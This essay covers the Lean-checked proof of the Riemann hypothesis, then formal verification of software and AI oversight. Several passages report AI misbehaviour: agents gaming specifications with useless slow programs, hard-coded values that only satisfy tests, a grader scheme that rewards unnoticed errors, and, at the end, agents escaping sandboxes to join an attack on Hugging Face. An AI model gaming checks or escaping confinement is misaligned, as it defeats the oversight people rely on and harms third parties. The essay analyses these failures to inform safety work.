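*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two of the 175,187 files contain everything the release claims. Artificial Wasteland counts 19 lines of statements, or 24 with the list of axioms. For the classical hypothesis, the reader needs only Mathlib's definition. But the release also proves a generalized version, whose statements are in Alpöge's files and so had not gone through years of scrutiny.

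The generalized version concerns Dirichlet L-functions. These come from the zeta sum by multiplying its terms by certain repeating patterns of numbers, called characters. The pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 gives

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …,

which describes how the primes divide between those that leave remainder 1 and those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The generalized hypothesis is that every zero of every such function with a real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part ½.

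The statement would have been false if Alpöge had written "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0". For example, the pattern 1, 0 keeps only the odd terms, giving ζ(s)(1 − 1/2ˢ). The second factor is zero at every integer multiple of about 9.06i, including s = 0, so this function has infinitely many zeros with real part 0. Mathematicians can exclude such functions by allowing only primitive characters, those that don't come from a shorter pattern, but some of these still give a zero at s = 0, such as the one with pattern 1, −1, −1, 1, 0.

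The kernels accepted the proof, so the remaining risk is that a condition in the theorem's statement excludes too many points, making the theorem weaker than its name suggests. The statement excludes only points that mathematicians also exclude, and it uses Mathlib's own definitions of the L-functions. The name can still mislead, because some mathematicians use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for much larger families of functions. Sutherland states on his page that the proof covers only Dirichlet L-functions.

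The shorter version of the proof described below repeats the statements exactly, but they could mean slightly different things because it uses a newer Mathlib, in which some underlying definitions have changed. Sutherland found that the top-level definitions were the same, but said he had not formally checked that the two versions are equivalent. It would be very surprising if they were not equivalent.

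### From 17 million lines to a lecture

Alpöge was right that most of the code was unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, published a proof of the same five theorems in 112,827 lines, of which about 76,000 are code. After five days, the proof was less than a hundredth of its original length. A second edition, meant for readers, has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein checked the compact edition in a five-hour run, and all six kernels that come with Lean accepted it.

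Shorter code still doesn't explain why the proof works. Rubinstein had released a 164-page guide the day after the announcement and a 265-page version the day after that, written with the help of AI systems from three companies. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, in the style of classical number theory, but it only reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. At that stage, readers could learn from the guide how the proof ends and which facts it needs, but not why those facts are true.

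*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online atlas, divides the argument into 14 components. Its makers also used Lean to check one piece in isolation. They explicitly assumed the bound on the prime error and confirmed that the hypothesis follows. This is a useful way to start on a machine-written proof, because once a kernel has accepted that the bound implies the hypothesis, readers know that anything surprising must be in the proof of the bound.

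The most complete account so far is Baiying Liu's, at about 700 pages. It follows Sernau's readable edition, but gives a full written proof of the generalized version that relies only on the published literature, not on Lean. Liu thanks several AI systems for help with drafting, reasoning and auditing, and a reader for finding an error. No independent reader appears to have checked the whole text yet. As with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, the Lean verification can't replace such a check.

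Other explanations were under way by early December. Three days after the joint statement, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, to produce a readable proof. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. About two weeks after the release, people had an outline, a long draft and the beginnings of expert exposition, but not yet an account that the field had read and accepted.

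### A rival proof without Lean

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced another proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shared it with colleagues months earlier but had not finished writing it. Williams reported on 24 November that mathematicians were still working through it.

The machine-checked proof was certainly correct, but nobody had read it. People were reading Masullo's argument, but determining whether it is correct could take experts months unless someone formalizes it. If it works, it may well be easier to learn from than the machine-checked proof.

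Fukui had a similar experience on a smaller scale. A journal returned a 60-page manuscript in which Fukui claimed that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer thought a mistake very likely, without having looked for one, and recommended formalizing the argument in Lean with AI agents. Lean accepted large parts of it, but the last step could not be completed without a claim that the manuscript had never proved. Fukui had confused an expression not being the square of a polynomial with its value never being a square. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but its value is a square when t = 0.

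### Papers and code together

OpenAI took a more traditional route with its next major result, releasing six papers on 4 December in which an internal model disproves the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The papers construct "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The smooth four-dimensional conjecture is different from the Poincaré conjecture that Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a Lean proof.

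Topologists can therefore begin reading without waiting for someone to turn code into prose, and they already know that the main theorem is true. They still have to compare the papers with the code, as Bastounis and colleagues did for Navier–Stokes, and any results beyond the main theorem depend on the written proofs.

### Is a checked proof enough?

A machine-checked proof is enough for anyone who only wants to use the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers that assume it, and the conclusions of those papers became theorems on 20 November. For example, Gary Miller showed in 1976 that a certain fast test for prime numbers never makes a mistake if the generalized hypothesis is true. Someone can rely on that test without knowing about theta lifts.

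But mathematicians wanted more from this problem than the answer, which nearly all of them had expected. Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March that they value it partly because "we’re pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve it, or else a new connection between distant areas. Four days after the release, Williams judged that the proof was too long, broad and rough for anyone to say whether it contains such ideas. The shorter editions and Liu's text have since made that much easier to check.

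In the same month as that interview, Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, predicted that mathematicians would increasingly meet proofs without the reasoning people need to discover or understand them. They describe how experts judge an argument by its "smell" before checking the details. A good proof has a visible strategy and shows which parts are difficult and which are routine, so a reader who finds a wrong sign can expect to repair it. Language models can imitate the look of such a proof, so the smell is a poor guide to whether an AI-written argument is right.

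Lean solves this part of the problem completely, because its kernel checks a proof's logic regardless of style. However, experts also used a proof's visible strategy to judge where else its method might work, and they can't judge that from the kernel's result. Klowden and Tao estimated that formalizing a proof takes five to ten times as long as writing it. For the Riemann hypothesis, the formal proof came first, and writing the proof in prose was the slower step.

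Fukui calls the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why an "understanding debt", and argues that people must close this gap because "methods only travel through minds". Papers posted on 29 November, nine days after the release, complicate this claim. In them, Liu and the company Axiom Math separately extend the result to Dedekind zeta functions, which play the same role for many larger number systems. Both use the same basic strategy but carry it out differently. So the method did spread, with AI systems helping at least one of the two teams. From outside, it is hard to tell how much of this depended on a person understanding the original proof. But a mathematician who wants to try the method on a completely different problem still needs to know what makes it work.

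In October, Jeremy Avigad, Kevin Buzzard and their co-authors warned that a lousy formalization is worse than none, but they were writing about theorems that people had already proved. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians learned something they badly wanted to know from even the least readable version of the machine-checked proof. It also gave Sernau and Liu a reliable starting point. An unreadable proof in prose would have been far worse, because readers would have had to wonder whether the obscure parts were wrong.

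Thurston's view that mathematicians really want understanding is therefore not a reason against releasing a proof like Alpöge's, as long as somebody later explains it. It isn't settled who will do that because, as with OpenAI's October papers, explaining someone else's proof earns little credit.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for its $1 million prize require publication in a qualifying outlet, a two-year wait and "general acceptance" by mathematicians. Fukui considers these rules obsolete for problems with an agreed formal statement, because they date from a time when no one could check correctness directly. The wait does seem unnecessary to establish that this theorem is true, but mathematicians may need about that long to write an account that a good graduate student can follow.

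## Software and AI oversight: what carries over from checked proofs

People could accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude and Levent Alpöge produced in November 2026 without trusting Claude, because the kernels would have returned the same result for the same code from a dishonest author. This kind of checking appeals to anyone who wants to use AI systems' work without relying on their honesty. But AI systems write far more software, research and advice than mathematics, and people can check very little of that other work this way.

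### When a check can be exact

A kernel can settle a mathematical question because three conditions hold:

- Someone has written down exactly what the proof must establish.
- The program that judges the proof is small enough for people to examine, and it is independent of whatever wrote the proof.
- The answer does not depend on facts about the world, so nobody has to measure anything.

Drug safety fails the last condition because it depends on how bodies react. Sorting a list of numbers meets all three, although it is easy to specify incorrectly. If the only requirement were that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list would count as correct. The output must also contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A Lean proof that a program meets both requirements covers every possible list, including those nobody has tested.

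Real programs only partly meet the last condition because they run on physical machines and depend on compilers and other software that may have errors. Crichton (2026) points out in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean* that many tools leave another gap by verifying a model of a system instead of the system itself. For example, engineers can use the design language TLA+ to prove that a scheme for keeping servers in agreement works, but TLA+ can't check whether their Rust program follows it.

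### lean-zip: what Lean had proved and where the bugs were

Zlib is a compression library, written in C, that countless programs contain. In February 2026 Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO set Claude to work on converting it to Lean. By the count in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), the project, lean-zip, took about 660 Claude Code sessions over two months. De Moura's *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes the steps. Claude wrote a readable Lean version, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved theorems about it. With the names shortened, the main one is

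```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

The proof shows that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it gives back the original. The size limit comes from a cap on the number of steps, which Claude used to get the proof through, and has nothing to do with compression itself. De Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed the cap. By June, Lean's developers were showing a version in which the caller chooses the limit.

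The theorem is weaker than it looks. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it, if the decompressor did the same. The tests and the project's other proofs have to provide the evidence that lean-zip really compresses data in zlib's format. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor made, so it does not cover files that attackers construct themselves.

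In April Kiran Gopinathan, who three months later reduced the false Collatz disproof to a proof of `False`, had Claude try to break the library. He explains in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* that he removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up on code it knew to be verified. Claude used fuzzers, programs that run software on huge numbers of altered inputs to find crashes. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours, tried 105,823,818 inputs and exposed two bugs. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger either.

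| Part of the software | Proofs | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Compression and decompression | Round trip and related theorems | None |
| Reader for ZIP archives | None | Crash when a file gives a false size |
| Lean's runtime, written in C++ | None | Memory overflow |

A ZIP file's header gives the size of the compressed data. Nobody had proved anything about lean-zip's archive reader, which used this number without comparing it with the size of the actual file. A header that gave a size of several exabytes therefore made the program try to allocate more memory than the computer had. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the number first.

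The other bug was more serious. To store n bytes, Lean's runtime reserves n + 24, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It adds them in 64-bit arithmetic, where numbers restart from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If the header gives the size as 2⁶⁴ − 1, adding 24 yields 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program can read far more data into that space, overwriting whatever is next in memory. Attackers have long used such overflows to take control of programs. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 released until then.

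The title of Gopinathan's post is a little unfair, because Lean had proved nothing about the code at fault, as he says himself. The fuzzers found no memory errors in the proved part. But someone who opens a malicious file runs all three parts, and they could not have learned from the word "verified" on the package which part had been proved. More work could have extended the proofs to the archive reader, but no theorem about lean-zip could have ruled out the overflow, because every such theorem assumes that the runtime does what Lean's logic prescribes.

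Most ordinary software is more like the archive reader than the compressor. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete web application that Claude wrote in Lean. The developer proved only a few facts about the application and warns that the rest is only as reliable as its tests.

### Proving things about code in other languages

Few companies will rewrite their software in Lean. Aeneas, which Lean's website credits to Son Ho, Jonathan Protzenko and Aymeric Fromherz, translates programs into Lean from Rust, a language popular for security-critical code. The Rust compiler ensures that while one part of a program can change a piece of data, no other part can access it. Aeneas can therefore turn a function that alters an array in place into a Lean function that takes an array and returns a new one. Nobody has to prove that the rest of the program didn't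 change the array, which is much of the work in verifying C. Arithmetic that might overflow becomes a function that returns either a number or a failure, so a proof that the program succeeds also rules out overflows.

Microsoft uses Aeneas on SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a process in which engineers write Rust as they normally would, AI agents write the proofs, and people review the specifications. The formal specification follows the published standard almost line by line so that a cryptographer can compare the two, and the team can run the specification on the standard's official test values. The finished proofs cover SHA-3 and ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, in code that preview versions of Windows already use. Some of these proofs rely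 on short, human-reviewed descriptions of special processor instructions that the code calls.

Aeneas handles only a subset of safe Rust. In "unsafe" Rust, programmers are responsible for some of the checks the compiler usually makes, and Lean's developers say it accounts for about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software. A Google team is building Anneal for this code. Programmers put specifications in the comments beside each function, and Anneal produces a receipt listing what they have proved, what they have assumed and what is wrong. Such a receipt for lean-zip would have shown that the archive reader had no proofs. Anneal's website warns that the tool is "not yet a trustworthy oracle for program correctness", though already useful for finding bugs.

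Two projects in late 2026 proved properties of compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026) describes these proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents proved key security properties of the reference code for Signal, the encrypted messaging system, including that a stolen key does not expose earlier messages.

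The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, although Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) say only "over three million" in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a formal description of the processor. At a line a minute, one person working full time could read the trusted lines in about eleven weeks and the proofs in about 52 years.

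### How often AI systems succeed

According to *Eureka* (2026), general-purpose models given 128 tries but no feedback proved between 10.6% and 19.6% of VERINA, a set of 189 small programming tasks. Agents that revise their work using Lean's error messages each proved at least 84.7%.

The biggest jump was on VeriContest, a set of 1,007 competition problems with solutions in Rust. Its creators reported in May that the best model, GPT-5.5, could prove 13.95% of the solutions correct in one attempt using the Verus verifier. In October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved them all, at a median cost of $1.20 per theorem. They work for the company that built the Lean-backed verifier, and the conditions were much easier, since each agent had three hours, up to 40 official checks and unlimited use of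 Lean in between. Much of the gain also came from the newer model. When Opus 5.5 used Verus instead on the 50 problems with the longest proofs, it failed on only one.

Other tests are harder. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) uses 159 Rust programs, some of which can be proved correct only with the help of a substantial mathematical theorem. In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), agents had to write both the programs and the proofs in projects spread over many files, and a project counted only if they proved every specification in it.

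| Test | Best result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| VeriContest, 1,007 programs | 100% | Serbanuta and colleagues |
| AutoSpec, 93 smaller programs | 89.2% | Li and Wang |
| AutoSpec, 66 larger programs | 50.0% | Li and Wang |
| Vero, 43 projects (mid-2026 models) | 63% | Ye and colleagues |

Some of the AutoSpec proofs concern an idealized version of the program. Li and Wang replaced many of the computer's numbers with mathematical ones, which never overflow or need rounding. Suppose a program finds the average of 200 and 100 by adding them and halving the result. With mathematical integers, it returns 150. If the program stores its numbers in eight bits and lets them wrap around after 255, the sum is 44 and the program returns 22. A proof about the idealized program would not rule out this error.

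### Specifications are the weak point

CLEVER, an earlier benchmark, tests whether AI systems can write a specification, a program and a proof from a description in English. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents audit CLEVER's 161 human-written reference specifications. The agents judged 80 of them to be wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. Where the benchmark's own material was sound, the best system succeeded up to 96.2% of the time, a higher success rate than people had achieved in writing the specifications.

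AI systems have trouble with definitions too. *Turing Agent* (2026) reports that in a test on theoretical computer science, over 97% of its system's formal statements compiled, but only 57% to 62% counted as successful translations. An agent can also meet a specification with a useless program. *P³* (2026) notes that agents sometimes pass VERINA's tasks with programs whose running time grows exponentially, because the specifications don't limit it.

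De Moura's claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" holds for a proof of a fixed statement, but an agent can still game the statement by returning a program that satisfies it and is far too slow to use. He also offers a good remedy, which is to use a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and have the AI system prove that its fast version always gives the same answer. Speed would still need a separate requirement.

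Attempts at proof can also expose bad specifications. The system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) settled all 189 VERINA tasks, counting proofs that a task was impossible as stated. Such a refutation means that either the program or the specification needs fixing. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that GitHub's Lean Squad, which writes its own specifications for existing code, found real bugs in a drone autopilot this way.

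### When checking costs more than producing

Many plans for supervising advanced AI depend on work being easier to check than to produce. If it is, people can oversee systems more capable than themselves, just as someone who could not have found Alpöge and Claude's November proof can run con-leche on it in a few minutes.

In most research, AI now produces results faster than people can check them. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran swarms of AI agents on several areas of optimization and physical science, and within weeks had more output than they could review in months. They cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

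Reviewers find honest mistakes more easily than deliberate ones, because an author who wants to hide a flaw can put it where they are least likely to look, such as in a long calculation or behind a citation. A kernel checks every step by the same rules, so a dishonest author can succeed only if the kernel has a bug or the statement is faulty.

### Models that grade their own proofs

Where no exact checker exists, developers often train a model using scores from a grader, usually another language model. DeepSeekMath-V2, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in November 2025, was an early example for proofs in prose. DeepSeek first trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). Because a verifier can give the right score while citing faults that don't exist, another model checked whether the faults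 it listed were real. DeepSeek then used the verifier's scores as the reward for training a model to write proofs.

That model also had to grade its own proofs. The verifier's score for the proof made up 0.76 of the reward, and the accuracy of the model's self-assessment made up the other 0.24. If the verifier gives a proof 0, the model can still earn 0.24 by also rating it 0, but earns nothing if it rates the proof as correct. If the verifier mistakenly accepts a flawed proof, however, the model earns the full reward by rating it as correct. The scheme therefore rewards the model for reporting an error only when the verifier can find it.

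DeepSeek responded to this weakness by improving the verifier along with the prover. It used extra computing to check the hardest proofs many separate times, and used the results as new training data. The finished model reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Later projects have kept the separate reviewer but dropped the training. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's swarms, for example, a fresh agent reviews every result.

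A grader's mistakes do more harm in training than in a single check. Suppose a model can't solve a problem and writes 20 wrong proofs, and the grader passes 12% of wrong proofs, as the small models in the Ramanujan Challenge did. If the grader's errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 20 will pass. Training then makes the model more likely to write proofs like that one, which may have passed only because its gap was hard to see. If the reward came from Lean instead, all 20 would score zero and the model would learn nothing from them, which is much better than learning to write wrong proofs that look right.

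Software tests can be gamed, as AI graders can. De Moura says that a C compiler written by Anthropic's agents contained fixed values whose only purpose was to satisfy the tests.

### Measurable failures and research judgment

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. Two studies from August 2026 suggest that AI agents are already good at one part of this work and poor at another.

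*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents at Anthropic that worked on ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each failure came with a way to measure it, so an agent had a score to improve, much as a prover has Lean's error messages. But a better score doesn't prove that a failure is fixed, because a model that deceives less on the test may still deceive people in situations the test doesn't cover.

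In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A score slightly below chance may be luck, but there is no sign that the newer models had learned to judge the proposals.

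The studies used different models and tasks, so they are not a controlled comparison. The human figure also shows that people often disagree with the labels, so "better proposal" has no exact definition to train on. The agents' success with the ten failures does not show that they can also decide which problems are worth working on. If a company relied on them to choose problems as well as solve them, it might get many well-tested solutions to problems that were not worth its time.

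### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed applying something like proof checking to AI systems themselves. The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a proven upper limit on the probability that it does not.

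Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. The world model would describe how blood sugar responds to food and insulin, and the specification might be that blood sugar almost never falls below a dangerous level. The verifier would have to show that the specification holds for every meal and every patient the model allows.

People can check such a proof as strictly as Lean checks a theorem. But nobody can prove that the world model matches the world, or that the specification captures everything people mean by "safe". If the model leaves out the effect of exercise, the proof remains valid, but a patient who goes for a run may still collapse. The overflow in Lean's runtime was this kind of failure, because the proofs about lean-zip assumed a machine that behaved differently from the real one.

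Dalrymple and colleagues accept that any guarantee is relative to the model, but reply that the model doesn't have to be perfect. It can allow for a range of possibilities where scientists are unsure, and it needs detail only about whatever could cause the harm in question. Experts can read and criticize it, which they can't do with the billions of numbers inside a neural network. The system can also switch to a safe mode if its observations contradict the model. Similarly, a specification can rule out particular harms without defining everything that people value.

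This reply is convincing for devices with a narrow job. The Signal proofs already have the same structure on a small scale, with the description of the processor as the world model, the security properties as the specification and Lean as the verifier. The reply is much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, because the harm the assistant might do depends on how people act on its advice, and nobody has a mathematical model of that.

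A more modest use of proof is to verify the software that confines an AI system, such as its sandbox and the rules about what it may access. The proof also has to cover any services that the system can reach from inside the sandbox. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which agents in a cybersecurity test exploited such a service to get out of their sandboxes and onto the internet. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A proof about the sandbox software alone would not have prevented the escape.
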